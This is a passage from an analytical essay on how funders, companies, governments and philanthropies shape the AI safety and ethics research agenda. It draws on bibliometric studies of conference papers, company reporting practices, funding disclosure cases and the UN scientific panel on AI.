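|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| B | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| C | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Everyone | 100 | 48 | 48% |

If every person counts equally, 48 percent are in favor of the chatbot explaining, so it should decline. Counting every tradition equally raises the average to about 61 percent, so it should explain. Weighting people by how often they use ChatGPT would give a third figure. All three are ways of averaging humanity's moral views, and someone at the company would have to choose one before any consultation could settle the matter.

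Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that religions can supply the figures for such a table. He told Fortune that the idea of religion as a rule book fits traditions based on scripture, mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Many others consist largely of rituals, relationships and habits that their members do not think of as a system of ethics. A company that asks each religion for its moral principles will get clear answers from some, but from others it will get answers that somebody wrote for the occasion.

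## Measuring which harms AI research covers

Outsiders can count what researchers publish, though they can't check which questions guests raised in private meetings at an AI company. Several teams have sorted thousands of papers by topic to find out which harms researchers study and which they neglect. Their results depend heavily on what each team counted as a topic.

### Safety and ethics at ten conferences

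In November 2026 Silva and Oduro published a count they had made to test whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About three quarters came from four machine learning conferences, a fifth from three language processing conferences, and the remaining 2.5 percent from three conferences on ethics and society.

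A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. Ethics meant research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The other two classes were the reliability of ordinary systems and everything else. In a second pass, the model removed papers that treated safety or ethics as a minor topic, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The model also recorded whether each abstract mentioned harm to people and how it dealt with race.

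Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213, but its share stayed between about 5 and 7 percent because the conferences were growing too. Safety overtook ethics in 2025. The totals can't show whether ethics would have grown faster without safety, which may have crowded it out in the way Crenson found economic development could crowd out air pollution as a political issue.

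Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11 percent of the safety abstracts, compared with 78 percent of the ethics abstracts. Within safety, the share was 2 percent for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 22 percent for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 46 percent for auditing. About 1 percent of safety papers included a study of people, compared with about 10 percent of ethics papers. The high cost of such studies may explain part of this difference.

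Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as a label in a dataset, and none named Black communities. One branch of safety research tests models for harmful or untrustworthy output, which by definition includes biased output, yet race was not a substantial topic in any of its 91 papers. Across both classes, Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focused on race. The three ethics conferences published 55 percent of these, and the four machine learning conferences published 12 percent. In several of the 254, researchers found that safety measures did harm but still presented the findings as ethics. Filters for toxic language, for example, can work badly for speakers of African American English.

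### How definitions affect the results

The model's instructions were to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Silva and Oduro warn that this makes the finding that race research counts as ethics "partly true by construction". They rely instead on three measures they consider independent of the classes: how often safety papers discuss race, whether researchers describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics, and where those researchers publish.

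Only the place of publication is clearly independent of how papers are classified. The number of safety papers that discuss race depends on which papers count as safety, and the instructions had already excluded most work on biased language models from that category. The vocabulary measure has a similar problem, because someone who studies racial bias can hardly avoid the word "bias", which is typical of ethics papers.

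The gap between 11 and 78 percent is also partly due to the definitions. A paper counted as ethics only if it concerned harm to people. In safety papers, a general reference to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk did not count as harm to people, so a paper on preventing an AI-assisted pandemic might have been counted as mentioning no harm to people.

The share of safety papers that mention harm depends partly on which topics count as safety. The ethics class includes 690 papers on stereotypes and other social bias. If these counted as safety instead, and mentioned harm as often as the average ethics paper, the share would rise from 11 to about 27 percent. The gap between the two fields would still be large.

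Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition of safety because it resembles the one in the frameworks that AI companies use to decide when to act. Their results are best read as a measure of what that definition leaves out, and less as evidence about everyone who would call their work AI safety.

To check the coding, a second language model, from a different developer, repeated it on samples. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, and 85 percent of the time on whether it mentioned harm to people. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.91 for naming Black communities and 0.70 for mentioning harm. It was only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper, the judgment that determined which papers stayed in the count.

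One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the study's original labels in 96 of them. This check is useful, but it could not catch mistakes that both models made, and the judge was not independent. The growth of safety research is probably the most reliable result, because the same definition applied in every year, but part of that growth reflects the arrival of language models capable enough to count as "highly capable systems".

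### Who writes papers together

A topic may stay within AI safety or AI ethics because the researchers who know about it rarely work with those in the other field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this separation in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, most of which Silva and Oduro also used. They selected papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. They then mapped the network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had coauthored one.

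In this network, 83 percent of the links joined two people in the same field. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, about 50 percent of links would. However, Roytburg and Miller assigned researchers to fields by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. Two people who have each written two papers, including one together, will often get the same label for that reason alone. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they shuffled the labels at random, but this does not correct for the bias, so the true figure is probably below 83 percent.

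The few researchers who connect safety and ethics also seem less exceptional when compared with networks whose field labels were shuffled. The best-connected 1 percent of researchers lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields, and on 53 percent after the labels were shuffled. Most co-author networks depend on a few highly connected people, whatever the subject.

The two camps were not completely closed to each other. In the network, 17 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps, compared with 24 percent of pairs of safety researchers and 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

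The two studies also define safety differently. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections. They agreed with 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 percent of the safety labels, and put most of the remaining safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. The two sets of labels will therefore give different estimates of how much safety research neglects a harm.

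A safety researcher may use work on bias without writing any, so co-authorship captures only some of the contact between the two fields. The fields also share many venues. In the later count, two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the same machine learning and language conferences that published nearly all the safety papers.

### What companies publish

Neither study compared papers by who paid for them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, came closer by comparing five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They credited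 each institution according to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Company research concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly take place before release. Work on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies neglect what happens once people use their products. They belong to the AI Disclosures Project and want companies to open their usage data to researchers, so this conclusion supports their cause.

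The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The category for alignment had "pre-deployment" in its name, and each paper could go in only one category. Some papers on sycophancy were put in that category, although sycophancy affects users after release. The study describes no human check of the labels. When Strauss and colleagues used two language models to examine the papers on testing more closely, the models classified only 15 to 35 percent as dealing substantially with systems in use, but the split was similar for companies and universities.

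A separate keyword search for eight risky subjects matched 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The table gives the counts, with rates calculated from the study's totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
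| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies published much less than universities on medicine and misinformation, but about twice as much on accuracy. This fits a commercial explanation, because a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product. The rates were almost equal for persuasion and related behavior, which a company might prefer to avoid. But the numbers are small, and a keyword shows only that a paper mentioned a subject. A paper about helping clinicians write notes counts under medicine, for example, and only about a quarter of the medical papers were classed as safety research.

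*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics of 10,799 abstracts on "responsible AI" from 2010 to 2022. Of these, 391 came only from companies and the rest only from 100 leading universities. Companies wrote relatively more about explaining a model's decisions and about technical fairness, while universities wrote relatively more about human rights, moral questions and the environment.

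Universities employ philosophers and lawyers, while AI companies employ mostly engineers, so some of this difference would exist even if companies had no stake in the answers. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies and universities published on largely similar themes at ten conventional AI conferences, so company researchers' interests are not unusual in general. The differences remained at three conferences on responsible AI, so the choice of venue cannot fully explain them. But those conferences also attract lawyers and social scientists from universities, so it would be fairer to compare only computer scientists at the same conferences.

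### Reasons a topic may be missing

Biological weapons are among the dangers that worry frontier labs most, yet Silva and Oduro classified just one of the 2,182 safety papers they examined as mainly about biological risk. Adding papers on other dangerous capabilities, on models that deceive their developers, and on controlling such models brings the total to 28.

AI labs usually report their tests for biological weapons risks in documents that accompany a new model, which the count excluded, and publishing some details could help an attacker. The small number of conference papers therefore doesn't show that labs are avoiding the topic, since companies can spend heavily on research that rarely appears at conferences.

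Research on race is easier to find, but it appears mostly at ethics conferences, which partly explains its absence from safety papers. The gap can still do harm if the people who decide whether to release a model read only safety papers. In that case, the remedy would be to change what they read, and funding more studies might make little difference.

Researchers may also not study a subject because they think another is more serious. Silva and Oduro reject this explanation where the subject is race. They argue that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is. Their data cover topics and vocabulary, but not the severity of the harms or why researchers chose them, so the argument rests on their theory and their reading of the field's history. Strauss and colleagues suspect that the companies are influenced by both commercial incentives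 and a sincere belief that future catastrophes matter most, but either cause would produce the same counts.

About 6 percent of university papers dealt with the eight risky subjects, compared with 4 percent of company papers. If company interests were the main reason for the neglect, the difference should be much larger. Those interests can directly explain only this small gap, unless company money and jobs have also changed what universities study. The count also doesn't show how many papers the subjects deserve. Four percent might be too little for medicine alone, or plenty for a problem that a few good studies could settle.

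### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Comparing papers with and without company ties in the same journals removes some of the differences in publication habits. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) compared 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals this way. The team checked every funding and employment tie by hand and found that 49 percent of the papers had at least one author who had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

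The papers were sorted into five topics by their shared references. If company ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers on each topic would have had such ties. This was roughly true for mental health, political behavior and social network analysis. Papers with company ties were overrepresented in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on platform dynamics.

Critics of "distraction science" expected this pattern, in which companies support work on users more than work on their products. The independent papers leaned toward platforms, which also counts against the idea that independent researchers study users because they lack data on platforms. The mental health result fits the criticism less well, because that research could be very damaging to a social media company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether company ties changed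 what researchers studied or whether companies chose people who already had suitable interests.

Following one company over time can show whether it stopped studying something it knew how to study. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models. They scored each report on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released its early Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average for bias fell less steadily and partly recovered in 2025.

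Ten anonymous interviews with developers help explain the decline. One developer said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. On privacy and the working conditions of people who label data, Reuel and colleagues instead blame a lack of reliable methods.

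For environmental impact, this is better evidence of agenda-setting than a gap alone. The developers had reported the figures before, so they knew how to, and someone inside the industry described a motive for stopping. But ten people can't represent every company, and the scores cover only what developers published, so a company may still measure its energy use without publishing the result.

Testing whether funding changes researchers' questions would require following the same people before and after their funding changed. Suppose a social media company gives grants to 40 researchers and narrowly rejects 40 others. Beforehand, half the papers in each group are about how platforms work. Three years later, the share is 30 percent among the funded researchers and 48 percent among the rejected ones. The grants would then account for a drop of about 18 percentage points. If the share among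 the successful applicants had already been 30 percent when they applied, and had stayed there, the company would have selected researchers without changing what they studied.

None of these studies made that comparison. It would require a list of the applicants the company turned down, which only the company is likely to have.

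## Who else could set the questions

A rule requiring sponsors to publish rejected applications along with their grants would supply the missing list of projects they chose not to fund. Disclosure rules in AI research require much less, usually only that authors name who paid for a finished paper. Other remedies take the choice of projects away from the sponsor, bring outsiders into the laboratory, or let the people affected write the questions.

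### Disclosure and the pymetrics audit

The company pymetrics sold software for screening job applicants. Applicants did tasks like those in an IQ test, and a model scored how closely their results matched those of employees the employer considered successful. A team from Northeastern University audited the software and published the results in 2021 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The software passed because it met the four-fifths rule on discrimination in hiring.

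*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) uses this audit as its main example of compromised research. Pymetrics paid for the audit, provided the source code and set the scope. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and one of the academic authors sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The published paper disclosed the funding and the limits on scope, and stated that pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results.

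The main objection is that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness. Software that selects 10 of 100 men and 8 of 100 women meets the four-fifths rule. Employers still wouldn't know whether resembling the current staff is a good reason to hire someone, and a rejected applicant wouldn't know how to appeal.

Disclosure did not widen the audit's scope, and the reviewers may not have seen it, because they judged an anonymous manuscript and FAccT did not yet require full funding disclosures at the review stage. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited", so a customer had to find the paper to learn who had set the scope.

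In the audit's defense, outsiders could not have read the source code without the company's permission, and a narrow audit may be better than none. Young and colleagues think the team would probably not have submitted the paper if the results had been bad for pymetrics, but offer no direct evidence.

FAccT introduced more detailed funding statements in 2022, with an optional question about the sponsor's role at each stage of the research. Young and colleagues also want a registry of funding for whole laboratories, departments and universities, partly because students often don't know who pays for their work. A registry might show, for example, that most groups studying hiring software depend on companies that sell it. That pattern is hard to see from statements on individual papers, which also can't cover questions that nobody studies.

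Even simple disclosure of funding can fail. *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (Williams, 2019) found that Oxford University had received at least £17 million from Google over five years, mostly for technical research. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, also funded work on accountable algorithms at the Oxford Internet Institute, but two of the institute's papers on that subject did not mention the funding. The institute replied that it lists its corporate supporters on its website and that the same researchers had published criticism of the industry. It would not say how much Google's individual grants were worth.

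In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues criticize conflict-of-interest rules for applying mostly to individuals. A company can sponsor an ethics group for years while the group studies some issues and neglects the most sensitive ones, without any member breaking a rule. Universities have little reason to investigate, because doing so would risk their own income.

Herzog and colleagues want academics to agree as a profession on which work to refuse. A single refusal may achieve little. In one case they describe, based on real events, a law scholar declined to be the ethics adviser for a surveillance project because it conflicted with human rights norms. The applicants named her anyway and got the grant. She complained to the funding agency but never received an answer.

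### Funds that keep the payer away from the projects

An arm's-length fund takes a sponsor's money but lets someone else choose the projects. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers share the cost, and the institute's scientific committees select and review the studies. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed Harvard research linking fine particles in the air to higher death rates. The institute had an independent team reanalyze the data, and in 2000 the team confirmed the link, although vehicle makers were paying about half the institute's budget.

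This is good evidence that such a fund can protect unwelcome findings. It is weaker evidence that one would support unwelcome questions, because the institute exists to study the health effects of pollution, and whether cities should depend less on cars is mostly outside its remit.

The "fairness in AI" program that Amazon funded with the US National Science Foundation also limited researchers to one subject, fairness. The foundation reviewed the proposals and chose the winners without Amazon, which answers part of the criticism of the program.

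Britain's Alignment Project, run by the government's AI Security Institute, pools money from government, industry and philanthropy. By February 2026 it had £27 million and was funding 60 projects, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026). The Alignment Project's expert advisers guide its "direction and research focus" but have no say in individual grants. One adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded the nonprofit LawZero, which won up to £697,756 for a project he leads.

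Keeping advisers out of grant decisions is a safeguard, but an adviser who helps write a call for proposals can influence the results without seeing an application. The project announced its board on the day it published its first call, and Kahl could not establish whether the members had helped design that call. When a member of the House of Lords asked which interests the advisers had declared and what the rules on recusal were, the government's reply addressed neither question. Kahl stresses that this does not show wrongdoing by Bengio or anyone else.

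An arm's-length fund can also reproduce a sponsor's agenda by rewarding past success, as the public agency did in Holman and Bruner's simulation. A fund for AI ethics would face the same problem if it ranked applicants by publications that company money had helped them produce.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

A fund can change who gets money, but many important choices come later, when researchers pick a material or a dataset. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early on, when they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they find out, changing it is slow and expensive.

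Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, is meant for use during the early period. An analyst interviews the people building a technology and those who would buy it, regulate it or live with it, then writes scenarios in which each group reacts to what the others do. Both sides discuss the scenarios at a workshop. An engineer designing a sensor for food packaging might learn that shops would refuse to pay for it, or that shoppers would want to know what it was made of.

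Arie Rip and his colleagues organized such workshops for the Dutch nanotechnology program that preceded NanoNextNL. Haico te Kulve, who studied food packaging, found companies in a "waiting game", each holding back until others had shown that the public and regulators would accept nanotechnology. A workshop can help companies understand why they are all waiting, but it gives none of them a reason to go first. The analyst also chooses the participants, and people who don't yet know that a technology will affect them are hard to invite.

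Erik Fisher, who had criticized the conflicting aims of the 2003 nanotechnology act with Roop Mahajan, went further and joined Mahajan's engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. His method, socio-technical integration research, places a social scientist or philosopher in a laboratory for about 12 weeks. The visitor meets researchers regularly and goes through a current decision with them in four steps:

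1. What is the decision or opportunity?
2. What considerations bear on it?
3. What are the alternatives?
4. What might each alternative lead to?

A student choosing a solvent, for example, may have considered only price and purity. If someone asks her about alternatives, she might mention a less toxic one and realize that nobody has tried it.

Fisher later coordinated studies in about 20 laboratories in ten countries. The studies found that researchers were already making decisions with social consequences, though they rarely described them that way. The conversations sometimes led to changes in materials, experimental design or safety practices, some of which also improved the research. The evidence comes mainly from the visitors, who were judging the effects of their own work in laboratories that had agreed to host them.

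Daan Schuurbiers, who used the method in Dutch and American laboratories, distinguished two kinds of reflection. In first-order reflection, researchers look for better ways to reach their existing goals, while in second-order reflection they examine those goals and the values behind them. He reported some of both, but second-order reflection is much harder to act on. A student can replace a solvent within a week, but if she concludes that her project serves no good purpose, she still depends on a supervisor and a grant that commit her to it.

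More recent evidence on AI is discouraging. Researchers interviewed 17 people involved in two large American consortia for biomedical AI whose federal funding required work on ethics. The funding agencies tied continued support to the delivery of data, and money for ethics often arrived late. One team planned a community council to advise on data collection but had no budget for it for a year, and by then collection had begun. Some ethicists held office hours, but people mostly asked technical questions.

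The agency also replaced some ethics teams that scored poorly in review with better-rated teams from rejected proposals. These new teams had to work on projects they had not helped to design, with colleagues who had not chosen them. Interviewees said a committed project leader could give ethicists real influence, which suggests the arrangement can work. The sample was small, relied partly on referrals, and included more ethicists than computer scientists. Even so, the problems with budgets and timing were specific and resemble the late start at NanoNextNL.

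### Starting with patients' questions

Company-run consultations usually ask the public to respond to a question the company has written. The James Lind Alliance, a British program founded in 2004, instead brings together patients, carers and clinicians concerned with a particular disease and asks what they want research to find out. Staff combine similar questions and remove those that existing studies have answered. Patients, carers and clinicians, but not drug companies, then vote on a shortlist and meet to agree on a top ten.

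The first of these partnerships dealt with asthma, and its priorities, published in 2007, included breathing exercises. Britain's National Institute for Health Research later paid for a trial of the exercises with 655 adults. Patients who learned them from a physiotherapist or a DVD reported a better quality of life a year later than those who received usual care, although their lungs worked no better. A company that sells inhalers had little reason to pay for that trial. The trial might have happened anyway, since physiotherapists were already interested in the subject, but the partnership had identified it as something patients wanted.

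In a 2015 paper, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared 14 partnerships' priorities with registered trials. Drugs made up 18 percent of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, 37 percent of those in non-commercial trials, and 86 percent of those in commercial trials. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the conflict, because companies must by law test drugs before selling them, while teaching breathing exercises requires no license. But the gap between 18 and 37 percent suggests that public funding doesn't automatically go to the questions patients and clinicians want answered either.

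The method depends on people knowing that they have a problem. People with asthma know they have it, but a job applicant rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved. The organizers also choose the scope, so a partnership on treatments would probably exclude a question about air pollution. Funders are not obliged to act on the resulting top ten questions.

### Governments, philanthropies and rivals

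Anyone who takes over the agenda from companies will also have interests. The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give every government the same expert assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that countries widely agreed during negotiations that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but disagreed about the role of governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel and nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. According to a United Nations press summary, when the General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank.

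The panel published a preliminary report in July. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noted that the report named the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and did not publish the members' interests. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members must disclose any conflicts to the UN. Kahl adds that the UN assessed members' declarations before nominating them and agreed on recusals where necessary. Outsiders have not seen these declarations, so they cannot check them.

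In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. The Omidyar Network said in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclaimer quoted by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation. A donor with shares in an AI company may gain or lose from what the panel writes, but these ties do not show that the panel changed anything to please a donor.

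Tucker and colleagues found that the panel emphasized advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and gave much less attention to inequality and the widespread harms of existing systems. These priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues do not question the members' integrity, and the members may have judged catastrophic risks to be more serious. But the panel's report did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether this was the reason.

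Tucker and colleagues propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, clear rules for recusal, and pooled contributions, so that no single government pays for a particular piece of work. The critics also have ties, which are disclosed beneath the article. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

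A government can also stop funding research on a question it once supported. In 2025 the Trump administration ended federal grants on subjects such as health equity and workforce diversity, including some for AI ethics. An election could therefore end the project of a researcher who had avoided company money to stay independent.

Philanthropies can fund research on questions that neither companies nor governments want to pay for, but they choose among those questions too. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the London School of Economics announced a research group funded by a $5.3 million gift from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. The group's purpose is "determining which problems matter most", and it will focus mainly on the largest challenges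 from AI that could transform society.

That emphasis already settles part of the question the group was set up to study. Its members could still conclude that something else matters more, and their planned basic research might change their priorities. Nothing suggests that the donors will choose their conclusions. But a philosopher who wants to study how scheduling software affects warehouse workers would probably look elsewhere, because the problem is too small in scale for this group. At about the same time, the University of Toronto began a project on artificial consciousness with a large grant from Longview Philanthropy. Its premise is only that the question deserves serious attention, not that AI is or will be conscious. Both groups are hiring young researchers, who may keep working on these questions later in their careers.

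Companies object to their critics' funding in much the same terms that critics use about companies. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC News in late 2025 about a story on legal threats the company had made against nonprofits. OpenAI objected that a journalism fellowship had paid the reporter and that one of the groups in the story helped fund the fellowship. It did not object to the reporting itself. The funding would not make an accurate story wrong, but it may help explain why a newsroom had someone available to report it.

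A competitor can also fund true findings. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group, said it had identified 329 papers that Google had funded in some way, all on policy matters of interest to the company. Williams recounts that the group was later revealed to have received money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court. Anyone could still check the 329 papers, so Oracle's involvement bears more on why the group examined Google so closely than on whether its findings were true. A rival has little reason to pay for research into a practice that both companies profit from.

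### Several agendas and a shared blind spot

Every sponsor leaves something out, so having several independent sponsors may be more useful than looking for a neutral one. One sponsor may include what another omits, as RoboLaw did with the rights that euRobotics had set aside. Competing sponsors also have a motive to look for each other's omissions, which a single respected body would lack.

The European Union's rules on AI offer some support for this. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the Commission's expert group on AI, where about half of the 52 members represented industry. He and a colleague spent six months drafting "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger's proposed red lines included autonomous lethal weapons and systems that score citizens on their behavior. He told Williams that industry representatives and others then insisted on removing the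 phrase "red lines", and the final text called these uses "critical concerns". In 2024, however, the EU's elected Parliament and member governments adopted the AI Act, which banned some forms of social scoring. It did not ban autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to military systems.

The argument works only if the sponsors' omissions are independent. Suppose each sponsor has a 50 percent chance of overlooking a certain harm. If the omissions are independent, three sponsors will all overlook it about 13 percent of the time, and ten will all overlook it about 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that they all rely on the same company data, which does not record the harm, so they all miss it. Otherwise, each independently overlooks it one time in six. Each sponsor still misses the harm half the time, but all three miss it about 40 percent of the time. Adding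 seven more sponsors that use the same data would barely lower that figure.

The UN panel warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on tests and forecasts from developers and people close to them. Experts paid by different donors can reach the same conclusion because they all read the same company's results.

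Experts can also share a way of describing the subject. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared official definitions of AI from 2019 to 2026 and argued that they increasingly leave out the people who design and build it. The UN panel's 40 members agreed on a definition that continues the trend. If a definition treats AI as a system that simply exists, readers may ask how society should adapt to it before asking who decided to build it. Yet the panel wrote in the same report that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment, so the definition did not keep it from seeing developers' responsibility.

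Other omissions are deliberate. The panel's mandate, like the AI Act, excludes military uses of AI. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate UN talks, but speakers may find the subject hard to raise elsewhere. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), a keynote speaker at an international AI summit describes being pressed to remove a slide that opposed the use of AI for war crimes and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The speaker had already taken out references to Gaza. The organizers said the talk could go ahead only if the slide was removed or, to avoid singling out those companies, included hundreds of other logos.

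A new sponsor is most useful if its money, evidence and staff come from different sources than those of existing sponsors. A small fund run by people whom hiring software had rejected would probably add more than a second foundation that was built on technology wealth, hired from the same philosophy departments and read the same developers' reports. The fund would also overlook some things, such as the applicants the software had helped, but the existing sponsors would be less likely to overlook the same things.
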